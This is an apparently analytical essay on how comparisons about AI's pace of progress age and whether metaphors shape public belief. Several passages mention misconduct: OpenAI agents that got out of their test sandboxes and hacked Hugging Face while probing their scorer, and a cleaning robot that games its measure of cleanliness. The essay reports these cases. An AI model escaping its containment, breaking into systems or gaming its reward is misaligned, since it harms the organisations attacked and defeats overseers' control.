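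Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially so far, but they warn that tasks longer than METR's current maximum of about 30 hours may follow a different pattern. If 300-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 30-hour ones, the horizon will rise sharply even if models barely improve. If they are unusually difficult, the horizon will level off while models continue to get better, and many people will probably announce that AI has stopped improving.

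### Steam power

In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) uses the history of steam power to make a claim about methods. In his account, people first used steam power at scale in 1712, to pump water out of coal mines. More than 50 years later, a much more efficient engine could turn machinery, so factories no longer had to stand beside fast rivers. Steam locomotives and riverboats followed, then ships that could carry enough coal to cross an ocean, and in 1884 the turbine, which made electricity.

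Steam power gained new uses for two centuries, but around 1900 it stopped being the best solution to new problems. Steam cars lost to petrol cars, and steam was unsuitable for aeroplanes and rockets. Steam turbines still generate much of the world's electricity, and Brooks expects fusion plants to use them too.

Brooks applies this to neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He writes that both have had one success after another, but that further progress may need different methods. He doesn't say when, and admits that nobody knows how far current methods can go. He thinks new technologies take decades to become practical, so he wants researchers to start work on the successors now.

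This claim is weaker and easier to defend than a prediction that AI will soon level off. Two hundred years does not suggest that a plateau is imminent. Engines also kept improving after steam fell behind, because petrol engines and later jets were ready to replace it. AI could likewise keep improving after neural networks lose their lead if something better is ready, but Brooks worries that nothing will be.

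### Knowing the process

Alexander argues that the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand what produces it. For an epidemic, that means knowing how fast the disease spreads, how quickly people recover and how many can still catch it. Research on epidemics largely supports him. For the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size settled only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. But researchers knew that mosquitoes become scarce from May each year, so they could expect the turn before the case numbers showed it.

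Without such knowledge, forecasters tend to recognise a turn late. In Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak, the method in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* could not detect three turning points until five to ten days after they happened. But *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* shows that even someone who knows exactly how fast a disease spreads and how fast people recover often can't predict how large a small outbreak will become, because chance matters so much.

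Some AI forecasts do start from the process behind the growth. *METR Time Horizons*, another reanalysis of METR's figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of companies' computing. Without adding to its total computing, a company that uses 1% of it on reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold, but a company that already uses 50% can only double it. Unlike a fitted curve, this argument gives a reason for when growth would slow, and outsiders could check it if companies published how they divide their computing.

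Alexander suggests Lindy's law for anyone who doesn't understand the process at all. This rule of thumb says that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In the form he uses, a trend that is T years old has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting at least s more years. He dates the present era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old, so the chance that it would end within two years was 2/9, or 22%. The answer depends heavily on the starting date. If the trend began in early 2024, when METR's doubling time shortened, it is less than three years old and the chance is over 40%. If it began 80 years ago, the age Brooks gives for machine learning as a whole, the chance is about 2%. The rule also doesn't predict whether progress will slow down or speed up when a trend ends.

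Better evidence would need to show how AI progress happens, and each comparison would need different evidence. The epidemic comparison fits best if AI speeds up its own development, in which case companies that automate more of their research should also improve their models faster. METR found that Anthropic's pace has about doubled and guesses that AI accounts for most of the increase. This supports the comparison, but it covers only one company. The comparison would be weaker if research became much more automated and models improved no faster.

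The airspeed record would be the better guide if gains came in bursts after each new method and then faded. Reasoning models brought one such burst. If gains from training models to reason now shrink, and no new method replaces them within a year or two, the Wharton team's two-part model will look much stronger. The airspeed record would also be the better guide if investment fell while researchers still knew how to build better models, since that is roughly how the record ended.

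Evidence for the steam comparison would come from new kinds of problems, perhaps in robotics, where making neural networks larger stopped helping and a different method did better. METR's chart would not show this evidence, because the chart covers software tasks, which neural networks already do well.

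## How do comparisons go out of date?

A comparison usually goes out of date one part at a time, because it combines several claims and some stop being true sooner than others. To find out how much of an old comparison still holds, a reader can separate its claims, note when the speaker made each one, and check each against what has happened since. A claim may no longer be true, or it may still hold. Some claims are worded too vaguely for any evidence to count against them.

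The date of a comparison matters because its premise may no longer be true by the time someone repeats it. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI research, wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. Dreyfus had described the programs of 1965 fairly well, but his claim was no longer true in 1968.

### Overpopulation on Mars

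In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In the remarks, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), he put evil AI hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. He worried more that machines would displace workers in all kinds of fields, much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

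One commenter complained that the debate mixed up how soon dangerous AI might arrive with whether it would resemble the evil machines in Hollywood films. The commenter noted that Ng's short objection was that he saw no problem he could work on productively, which concerned neither question.

An evil AI could disprove his forecast at any time by arriving early, but nobody can confirm the forecast for centuries. His reason, that current AI systems were basic relative to human intelligence, was plainly true in 2015 but is already dated. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

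The Mars comparison is also misleading about how much warning people would get. If a colony of 1,000 people grew by 2% a year, its population would double every 35 years and take about 800 years to reach 8 billion. The settlers would have generations to see the problem coming. A quantity that doubled every four months, as AI's time horizon recently has, would grow by the same factor in under eight years.

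In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell argued that even a distant danger can need early work. They were responding to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had dismissed the danger because 67.5% of the experts he surveyed thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away. They replied that, by the same logic, people should ignore climate change. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That case shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about how far off a technology is, but it doesn't show how often experts make that mistake.

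Russell later answered Ng's comparison with another about Mars in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that AI research is more like a plan to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat.

Ng's claim that there was nothing useful to do went out of date before anything else he said. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of problems that people could study with methods already available. One example was a cleaning robot that learns to score well on its measure of cleanliness without cleaning.

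Nobody can test whether an AI has turned evil, and the replies to Ng argued that an AI could be dangerous without turning evil. One LessWrong commenter wrote that AIs deviate from their intended programming, and that this danger was no further away than a self-driving car that hits a group of people to avoid a dog. Dafoe and Russell argued that the risk comes from machines more intelligent than the people who set their objectives, and that these machines need not be malevolent.

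The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports them. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer in their test worked. That goal resembles the cheating robot's more than a Hollywood villain's, but the agents still broke into a real company. Before the attack, another commenter had objected that every technology causes accidents, and that people didn't give up fire because some got burnt. The attack doesn't refute that objection, because hacking a company is far less serious than wiping out humanity.

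By June 2023 Ng had changed his argument. Prominent AI scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had just signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and promised to consult people who thought it did. He no longer mentioned centuries, and instead of using the Mars comparison he compared the fears with past panics, such as the belief that lifts caused brain fever or that the car was a "devil wagon". The car is an awkward example because it was killing many people in Britain by 1934. But an objection like Ng's doesn't go out of date as time passes, because answering it requires explaining how AI could lead to extinction.

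### Airliners before the jet engine

In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, used a comparison with aircraft to argue that such worries were premature. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, LeCun, then at Meta, replied that people would first need at least a rough idea of how to build something that could outsmart a house cat, which nobody yet had.

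In the rest of his post, reproduced in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun compared the researcher's urgency to that of someone in 1925 demanding a way to control aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers over the oceans at close to the speed of sound. Nobody could have made the turbojet safe before it was invented. Engineers later made it safe through decades of careful refinement, without any magic recipe, and LeCun expected the same for AI.

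LeCun wrote that no aircraft had crossed the Atlantic non-stop by 1925, but John Alcock and Arthur Brown did it in 1919. In an earlier version of the comparison, which TechSpot quoted in 2023, he used the year 1930 and said that turbojets did not exist yet. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on one in January 1930, and his engine first ran in 1937. For those seven years, a well-informed person could have said truthfully that nobody had a working turbojet, even though Whittle had already designed one. Someone who says today that AI's turbojet is missing could be in the same position.

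People also died as engineers refined the jet airliner. The first one, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Metal fatigue caused two Comets to break up in the air within three months of each other in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage and found the fault, and engineers changed the design. LeCun's optimism therefore depends on the early failures of advanced AI being small enough to learn from, and on developers having time to learn from them before they build the next system.

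The premises in his posts and later remarks have aged very differently.

| Premise | Stated | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI design is as smart as a house cat | 2023 and 2024 | Overtaken for much reasoning and planning on a computer, but still stands for robots |
| Reaching a cat's level will take "years" | 2024 | Can't fail, because it sets no upper limit |
| Developers will have years to make AI safe as it gets smarter | 2024 | In doubt, since companies now release new models every few months |
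| Human-level AI needs an invention that nobody has made | 2023 to 2026 | Disputed, with no agreed test |
| AI smarter than people won't arrive within three years | September 2026 | Open until September 2029 |

### From house cat to robot

LeCun used the house cat comparison in his posts before the airliner one. In February 2023, he wrote that a house cat has far more common sense and understanding of the world than any large language model (LLM), the type of model behind chatbots. Language Log, which reproduces the post in *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), pointed out that "smart" can mean many things and that cats can't summarise the news.

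According to Slashdot, LeCun chose a cat because it has a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason, and a capacity to plan. The claim that AI systems can't reason or plan at all would now be hard to defend. AI products also have some persistent memory, since they can keep notes between sessions, but the underlying model doesn't keep learning from experience as a cat does.

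By February 2026 LeCun had narrowed the claim. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* quotes him as saying that no robot can do what a cat can do, and that he meant basic physical understanding and control, not high-level reasoning. This version is much easier to defend. It fits the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that it is easier to get computers to do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old child.

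But the narrower claim gives less support to LeCun's original argument that work on controlling very capable AI could wait. Breaking into a company's computers doesn't require balance or eyesight, so people may need to control an AI system long before any robot can jump onto a shelf like a cat.

### Is AI's turbojet still missing?

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, to build *world models*, which learn to predict what will happen next in the physical world and the effects of their own actions. His statements about LLMs have varied since then. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in April he said they fool people into thinking they are smart. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that in June he allowed that better language models could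 be one path to superintelligence, but "kind of a slow way". Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that in September he told an audience in Paris that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Different evidence would refute the June and September claims, because only the June claim allows that LLMs could eventually succeed.

He gives his reasons at length in a conversation with James Manyika, a Google executive. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun describes three limits:

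- A model that tries to predict every detail of its input works for words but not for video, where most details are unpredictable.
- A pure LLM doesn't plan by working out what each possible action would lead to.
- Developers have to train it for every situation it may meet, so an unusual question can suddenly make it look stupid.

LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every field, but he thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs. In his view, AI today is like aviation before the turbojet was invented.

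Results from 2026 are evidence against part of this. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, with research-level problems in its hardest tier. The best AI score on that tier was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI. A system that failed whenever a question differed from its training examples should have scored much lower.

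LeCun can accept this FrontierMath result without giving up his view, because in February he had already said that LLMs are strong where language supports reasoning, and listed code, mathematics and law. He also told Manyika that a computer can check programs and proofs, which lets a system practise on them without a person marking every answer.

The Hugging Face attack is more awkward for LeCun. At the February summit he said that agentic systems, meaning AI that acts by itself to reach a goal, can't exist without predicting the consequences of actions, and that LLMs can't do this. Five months later, by METR's count, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined in hacking a real company. His explanation, reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), was that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, inside "leaky and horribly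 designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Bad sandboxes explain how the agents got out, but not how systems with no grasp of consequences then broke into a company.

His best answer would be that these agents were not pure LLMs. He told Manyika that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a second neural network to pick the best, which he called a very primitive form of search. The distinction is real, and he made it before the attack. But no result could count against his view if he credits the additions for every success and blames the LLM for every failure.

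LeCun's argument about text has a similar problem. He says training on text alone can't produce human-level AI, because all the public text on the internet amounts to roughly as much data as a child takes in through its eyes in four years. That may be right, but the leading companies already train their models on images and by trial and error too, so they are no longer building text-only models.

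### The tree and the moon

Dreyfus also compared AI researchers' claims to the belief that someone climbing a tree is making progress towards the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the comparison in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), along with Dreyfus's term "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Her examples range from Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to OpenAI's GPT-3.

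A climber in a tree does get slightly closer to the moon with every branch. The mistake is to assume that the climb can continue, and an onlooker can't judge the height of the tree from how fast someone climbs. Finding the bend in a sigmoid from its early part is hard for the same reason. A higher score on one benchmark, or on ten that all measure the same kind of task, therefore can't refute Dreyfus.

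LeCun would have to give up much of his case if a system built mainly on a language model could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a person, or run a research project for months, choosing its own questions and recovering from its own mistakes. Alliancy reports that he expects an intelligence superior to ours to emerge eventually, but not in the next three years.

People who think language models are enough should also name a result that would change their minds. The tree would be the better description if, for several years, language models kept improving at mathematics and code while robots that rely on them hardly improved, and AMI Labs' world models overtook language models at physical tasks.

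### The coyote and the radiologist

Other comparisons aged badly because they were tied to overly ambitious predictions. In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that a radiologist was like the cartoon coyote who has run off the edge of a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten, and ten years have now passed.

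Hinton's premise about reading images has held up in part. Companies sell hundreds of AI programs for medical scans, and some match specialists at spotting particular problems. But the premise that radiologists mainly read images has not held up. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only about a third of their working time interpreting images. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, and hospitals still couldn't fill their vacancies. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

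Hinton's comparison of radiologists to a coyote that has already run off a cliff made his forecast less accurate than a plain statement about image analysis would have been. It implied that the whole job would disappear at once and that nothing could delay this. Instead, AI took over some of a radiologist's tasks and left others, while the number of scans grew. Students who had taken Hinton's advice not to train as radiologists would have made the shortage of radiologists worse.

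Promises about driverless cars were wrong mostly about how far the technology would get by a given date. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that ordinary people would have them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals, for use in ride services, by 2021. In 2022 Ford instead closed the company developing its self-driving system. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities. It has expanded since, but most people in the world still can't use a driverless car.

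Fast early progress had misled the forecasters about how much work was left. A car that completes 99 out of 100 trips without help will impress its passengers, but it still needs a driver. It might have to become a thousand times more reliable to do without one, and the situations it still can't handle are rare and therefore hard to train for.

People who expect AI to disappoint have since begun comparing it to driverless cars, which they describe as always five years away. That was a fair description in 2018. Now that Waymo carries large numbers of paying passengers, driverless cars are better evidence that a technology can arrive years late and then spread quickly where it works.

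### Why old comparisons survive

Some comparisons stay in use after their premises stop being true because people no longer notice that they are comparisons. In *The Career of Metaphor* (2005), Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner studied what happens as a metaphor becomes familiar. People preferred similes ("X is like Y") for new comparisons and understood them faster in that form. For familiar comparisons, they shifted towards metaphors ("X is Y"). In one experiment, a few similes that used the same new image were enough to start this shift. Bowdle and Gentner concluded that people understand a new comparison by matching the two things compared, but treat a familiar one as a category with a stock meaning.

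If this holds for AI, someone who has heard "takeoff" a hundred times no longer thinks of an aircraft, and has no reason to ask whether AI resembles one. Pease, Ackerman and Murray-Rust observe in *God, Servant, Master or Friend?* that "learning", "training" and even "artificial intelligence" began as metaphors and have become technical terms. Laboratory experiments provide good evidence that metaphors become conventional in this way, but they used sentences unrelated to the speed of AI and didn't test whether people notice when a familiar comparison has become false.

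Another explanation is that people judge AI by the system they last used. A person who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 because it invented references remembers that clearly and has little reason to try again. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, mentions in Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* that critics still complain about invented references, though the complaint no longer applies to modern models. This is an informal observation rather than a measurement. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people which model they last used, and when, before asking them what AI can do.

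Nerlich also compared AI metaphors from 2024 and 2025. Her August 2024 list contained many images of wonder and usefulness, such as the crystal ball, the oracle and the Swiss army knife. The 2025 list leaned towards criticism, with funhouse mirrors, Ouija boards and snake oil. She concluded that the dominant tone had moved from hype to critique in little over a year, and thought a better-informed optimism might be starting to follow.

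Her lists are weak evidence for that shift. She compiled the 2024 list with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and used a later version of Claude for the 2025 one. More importantly, the 2024 list drew on public discussion and marketing, while the 2025 list drew mainly on academic papers. Scholars who write about AI metaphors probably already preferred the snake oil metaphor to the crystal ball one in 2024. Monthly public surveys that repeat the same question avoid this problem.

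Even if Nerlich is right about the trend, a metaphor can fall out of use without becoming outdated. The crystal ball metaphor had largely disappeared from the academic literature by 2025, although no one had shown that AI was bad at prediction. Conversely, "stochastic parrot", which critics coined in 2021 for models that string words together without understanding them, is by Nerlich's account still a focal point for criticism, although the models have changed enormously.

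## Do comparisons change what the public believes?

People can repeat a comparison for years without changing anyone's mind. To test whether a comparison affects beliefs, researchers give similar groups the same facts in different words and compare their answers. They call a difference in the answers a framing effect. The best-known experiments with metaphors are about crime, and researchers have argued for more than a decade about how much to trust their results.

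### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky began by asking 28 people how they would deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. Those who imagined a beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it, while those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading.

The researchers then gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both groups saw the same crime figures. When the researchers asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others suggested social reforms, such as improving schools or reducing poverty.

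Four online experiments followed, with between 172 and 253 people in each analysis. The table gives the share in each group that favoured enforcement.

| Where the metaphor appeared | What participants did | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the report | Suggested a solution | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | Suggested a solution | 71% | 54% |
| One word before the report, not applied to crime | Suggested a solution | 64% | 65% |
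| One word in the first sentence | Chose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence | Chose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

Seeing the word "beast" beforehand made no difference unless the report applied it to crime. This fits Gentner's theory of analogy, in which listeners first match two things and then carry facts over from one to the other. A metaphor in the report's last sentence had no reliable effect either. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor works by changing how people interpret what they read next. If so, comparing AI to a rocket in an article's headline should influence readers more than doing so in its final paragraph.

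Hardly anyone noticed the metaphor's influence. In the first experiment, nearly everyone said the crime figures were the part of the report that had mattered most, and only 3% chose the metaphor. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, which reported a second set of experiments, found the effect even in people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read.

Even so, most people in the virus group of the first experiment wanted enforcement. The difference between the two groups works out at about 0.17 on Cohen's *w*, a common measure that is zero when groups answer identically. By convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

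### Attempts to repeat the result

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, suspected that other words in the crime report were adding to the metaphor's effect. The version with a single metaphor said that Addison had once been "in good shape" but that its "defense systems" had weakened, and both phrases suit a beast as well as a virus. The researchers wrote one version without these phrases and another that called crime a "problem". They also asked some participants which policies they preferred before showing them the report.

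They ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, the average was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain "problem". The first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably, but this one was large enough.

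Simply reading about crime changed opinions. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards, whichever version people read. An article about fast AI progress might likewise change people's views mainly through its subject rather than the writer's choice of comparison.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed its meaning. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated it at 59 in 2011 but 37 by 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as a reform, the effect reappeared in the experiment with 1,026 people. They also objected to using "problem" as a neutral comparison, because it is less vivid than "beast" or "virus".

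Reclassifying an answer once the results are known makes it easier for researchers to find what they expect, and the 2011 rating came from only 35 people. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a new experiment, without neighbourhood watch, in which 521 people chose between street patrols and education reform. They report that the metaphors again influenced the choice. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone classifies the disputed policy. Still, an effect that can disappear when researchers reclassify one policy out of five is probably not large.

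A German replication was less conclusive than its summary suggests. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and concluded that metaphors do frame reasoning. About a quarter of the answers mixed enforcement and reform equally. With those answers excluded, the beast group favoured enforcement significantly more often on a one-tailed test (p = 0.034), which counts a difference only in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would have given about 0.07, just above the standard 0.05 threshold. When the researchers included the mixed answers, as the original study had done, the difference was not statistically significant.

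Research on other topics also points to a modest effect. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) cites several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. These found that metaphors persuade slightly better than literal wording, but results varied widely between studies, and in some experiments metaphors made no difference or made a text less persuasive.

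### Fresh and familiar metaphors

A new metaphor might persuade better than one that people no longer notice. Metaphors for the speed of AI include both familiar ones, such as "takeoff", and newer ones, such as a car with a giant rocket engine. Ahrens and colleagues tested this difference with an invented newspaper article that urged the United Nations to intervene in a war between two fictional countries. One group read that the whole region would be "trapped" in war (a familiar metaphor), another that it would be "entangled" (a newer one), and a third that it would be "involved" (the literal word). Four other sentences varied in the same way.

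Across three experiments, the new metaphors had no simple, consistent effect on support for the policy. In the first, 331 people read a 310-word article. Those who saw the new metaphors rated its quality higher than those who saw literal wording (5.63 against 5.28 out of 7), and people who rated the text higher also tended to think better of the policy. The second and third experiments, with 301 and 608 people, used a 159-word article in which metaphors made up a larger share of the words. Readers noticed the novelty, enjoyed the article more, and in turn looked more favourably on the policy, but the higher quality ratings didn't lead to more support.

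Both explanations assume that liking the article leads people to support the policy, and this is their weak point. The researchers assigned the wording at random, but they couldn't assign people's opinions of the article. Someone who already favours intervention may find any article that recommends it clearer and more enjoyable.

The average ratings of the policy itself also provide little evidence that new metaphors are persuasive. In the first experiment, agreement with sending troops averaged 5.65 with familiar metaphors, 5.36 with new ones and 5.27 with literal wording. Readers rated the new wording as more novel than the familiar wording in only two of the five sentences.

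### Progress or Pandora's box

Fewer experiments have tested how frames affect opinions about AI. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues ran one in an online survey of a nationally representative sample. Some participants read about AI as social progress, and others read about it as a Pandora's box, the source of the world's evils in Greek myth. Those who read the social progress version were more supportive of AI on questions about developing, funding and banning it.

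The researchers also varied the pictures, showing virtual assistants, personal robots, menacing AIs from films, or no picture at all. The pictures had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text. A picture of a frightening robot next to an article may therefore matter less than many people assume, or matter only when paired with certain text.

Pandora's box implies a loss of control, because nobody can put the evils back. The experiment can't show whether readers responded to that implication or just to the bad news. The two frames also differ in more than their imagery, because "social progress" is a plain positive description rather than a comparison with something familiar. In the crime experiments, by contrast, both texts were about something bad. A gap between two frames also doesn't show whether one raised support or the other lowered it.

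### What Americans compare AI with

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans for their own metaphor for AI by having them complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They prevented participants from pasting in text and discarded answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 metaphors.

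Software grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 main metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. One group, "the synthesizer", combined answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef who mixes ingredients.

They also used language models to score each metaphor for how warm, competent and human-like it made AI seem. For human-likeness, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to sentences such as "He is a teacher" and "It is a teacher". The first is much more likely, so calling AI a teacher counts as treating it like a person.

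Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%. After completing the sentence, participants also said whether they trusted AI and were willing to use it. The metaphors and their scores accounted for 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to use it. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less.

None of this shows that metaphors cause trust. Someone whose work an AI company has copied may distrust AI first and call it a thief afterwards. A person who uses a chatbot every day may come to trust it and start to think of it as a friend, without either causing the other. Chatbots changed between 2023 and 2024, so people may have described them as warmer because they had become more pleasant to talk to. To test for a cause, researchers would have to assign metaphors to people at random, as in the crime experiments.

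Differences between groups also suggest that the explanation isn't simple. Women were more likely than men to describe AI as human-like, but Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that they may trust it less. Older people and people of colour also described AI as more human-like, and they tended to trust it more.

The survey asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, not for how fast it is improving. Readers can therefore learn a lot from it about what Americans thought AI was in 2024, but little about when they expected it to do their jobs.

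### Underestimating exponential growth

Another explanation for mistaken beliefs about AI's pace is exponential growth bias, which doesn't involve metaphors. It is the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become. Research on this bias goes back to experiments by Wagenaar and Sagaria in 1975.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) tested the bias with a question about a bank account. He told 455 Americans that they had deposited $1 at a fixed yearly return, and asked for their best guess of the balance after 20 and 40 years, without a calculator. Each person saw one of six rates, four of which are in the table.

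| Yearly return | Balance after 20 years | Guessed too low | Balance after 40 years | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | 79% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11.1 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |

At 10%, the typical error after 20 years was $3.73. Someone who adds ten cents each year and arrives at $3 makes exactly this error, which suggests that many people added when they should have multiplied. At 100%, the typical guess was off by $1.03 million, almost the whole balance. The fastest rate in the experiment was 500%, which multiplies the money by six every year. AI's time horizon has recently grown faster, about eightfold a year.

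A low guess about a real trend can be reasonable, however. Meikle's participants knew the rate would stay the same for 40 years, so there was only one right answer. Some earlier studies asked for forecasts of pollution, and a person who expects its growth to slow may have good reason to guess low. The same applies to AI if progress eventually levels off.

### Do people expect AI too late?

If exponential growth bias determined what people expect of AI, they would expect advances to come later than experts do. Meikle tested this too, with mixed results.

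In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers would be able to do 12 tasks, or whether they already could. Computers had already done four of them, but people still placed those four in the future. The typical answer was 2020 for beating a professional at poker, which a computer had done earlier in 2017, and 2030 for identifying types of cancer in patients, which Meikle dated to 2016. Between 5% and 15% of people said computers would never manage these tasks. This shows that many people were out of date, but they may have missed the news rather than misjudged exponential growth.

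The result went the other way when Meikle asked 388 people about the future, giving each person one of two questions. One group estimated when there would be an even chance that AI could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Their median answer was 2040, five years earlier than experts had said in a previous survey. The other group estimated when a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass as human in a typed conversation. Their median answer was 2030, while experts had said 2040. The comparison is rough because the experts were surveyed years before, but it doesn't support the idea that the public expected AI too late.

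Driverless cars are an even clearer counterexample. Meikle asked 100 people when driverless cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States, and the median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, who considered himself more pessimistic than most experts, had told him 2025 or 2030, so Meikle thought the public might be in for a surprise. In late 2026, driverless cars are still nowhere near 90%, so the public's date looks more sensible so far.

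### Resisting unwelcome conclusions

People may also resist a conclusion because they don't like it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Meikle asked 802 people how intelligent computers were compared with humans, and how much computers improved each year. He then showed them what their answers implied after 50 years. If someone thought humans were 1,000 times as intelligent as computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, their answers implied that computers would become about 600,000 times as intelligent as humans. Others answered the same questions with chimpanzees in place of humans.

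People agreed less with the result when computers overtook humans (an average of 4.29 on a seven-point scale) than when they overtook chimpanzees (4.54). The gap was wider among those who had chosen a growth rate of 50% or more, at 4.31 against 4.89. The extra resistance may well come from not wanting machines to surpass people. A person could also reasonably reject such a huge number and conclude that the original guesses were wrong, but that doubt applies to chimpanzees as well. For the whole group, though, the gap was only a quarter of a point.

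In another experiment, 639 people judged statements such as a prediction that by 2060, computers and robots would be capable of most tasks that humans can do today. Agreement with four such statements averaged 4.16. The average was almost the same, 4.15, when Meikle added pleasant consequences, such as the freedom for people to pursue their passions. It fell to 3.66 when he added unpleasant ones, such as mass unemployment.

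Motivated reasoning is one explanation, but people might just think mass unemployment is less likely than extra freedom. Anyone who expected machines to do most tasks but also expected new jobs to appear should have given the unpleasant version a lower score. The experiment doesn't separate beliefs about the technology from beliefs about its effects. Pethokoukis and Shumer disagreed over much the same distinction.

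Meikle and Bonner's 2024 paper *Unaware and Unaccepting* reports two experiments on both biases. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, several hundred Americans took part, and people rejected unwelcome conclusions about AI even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves.

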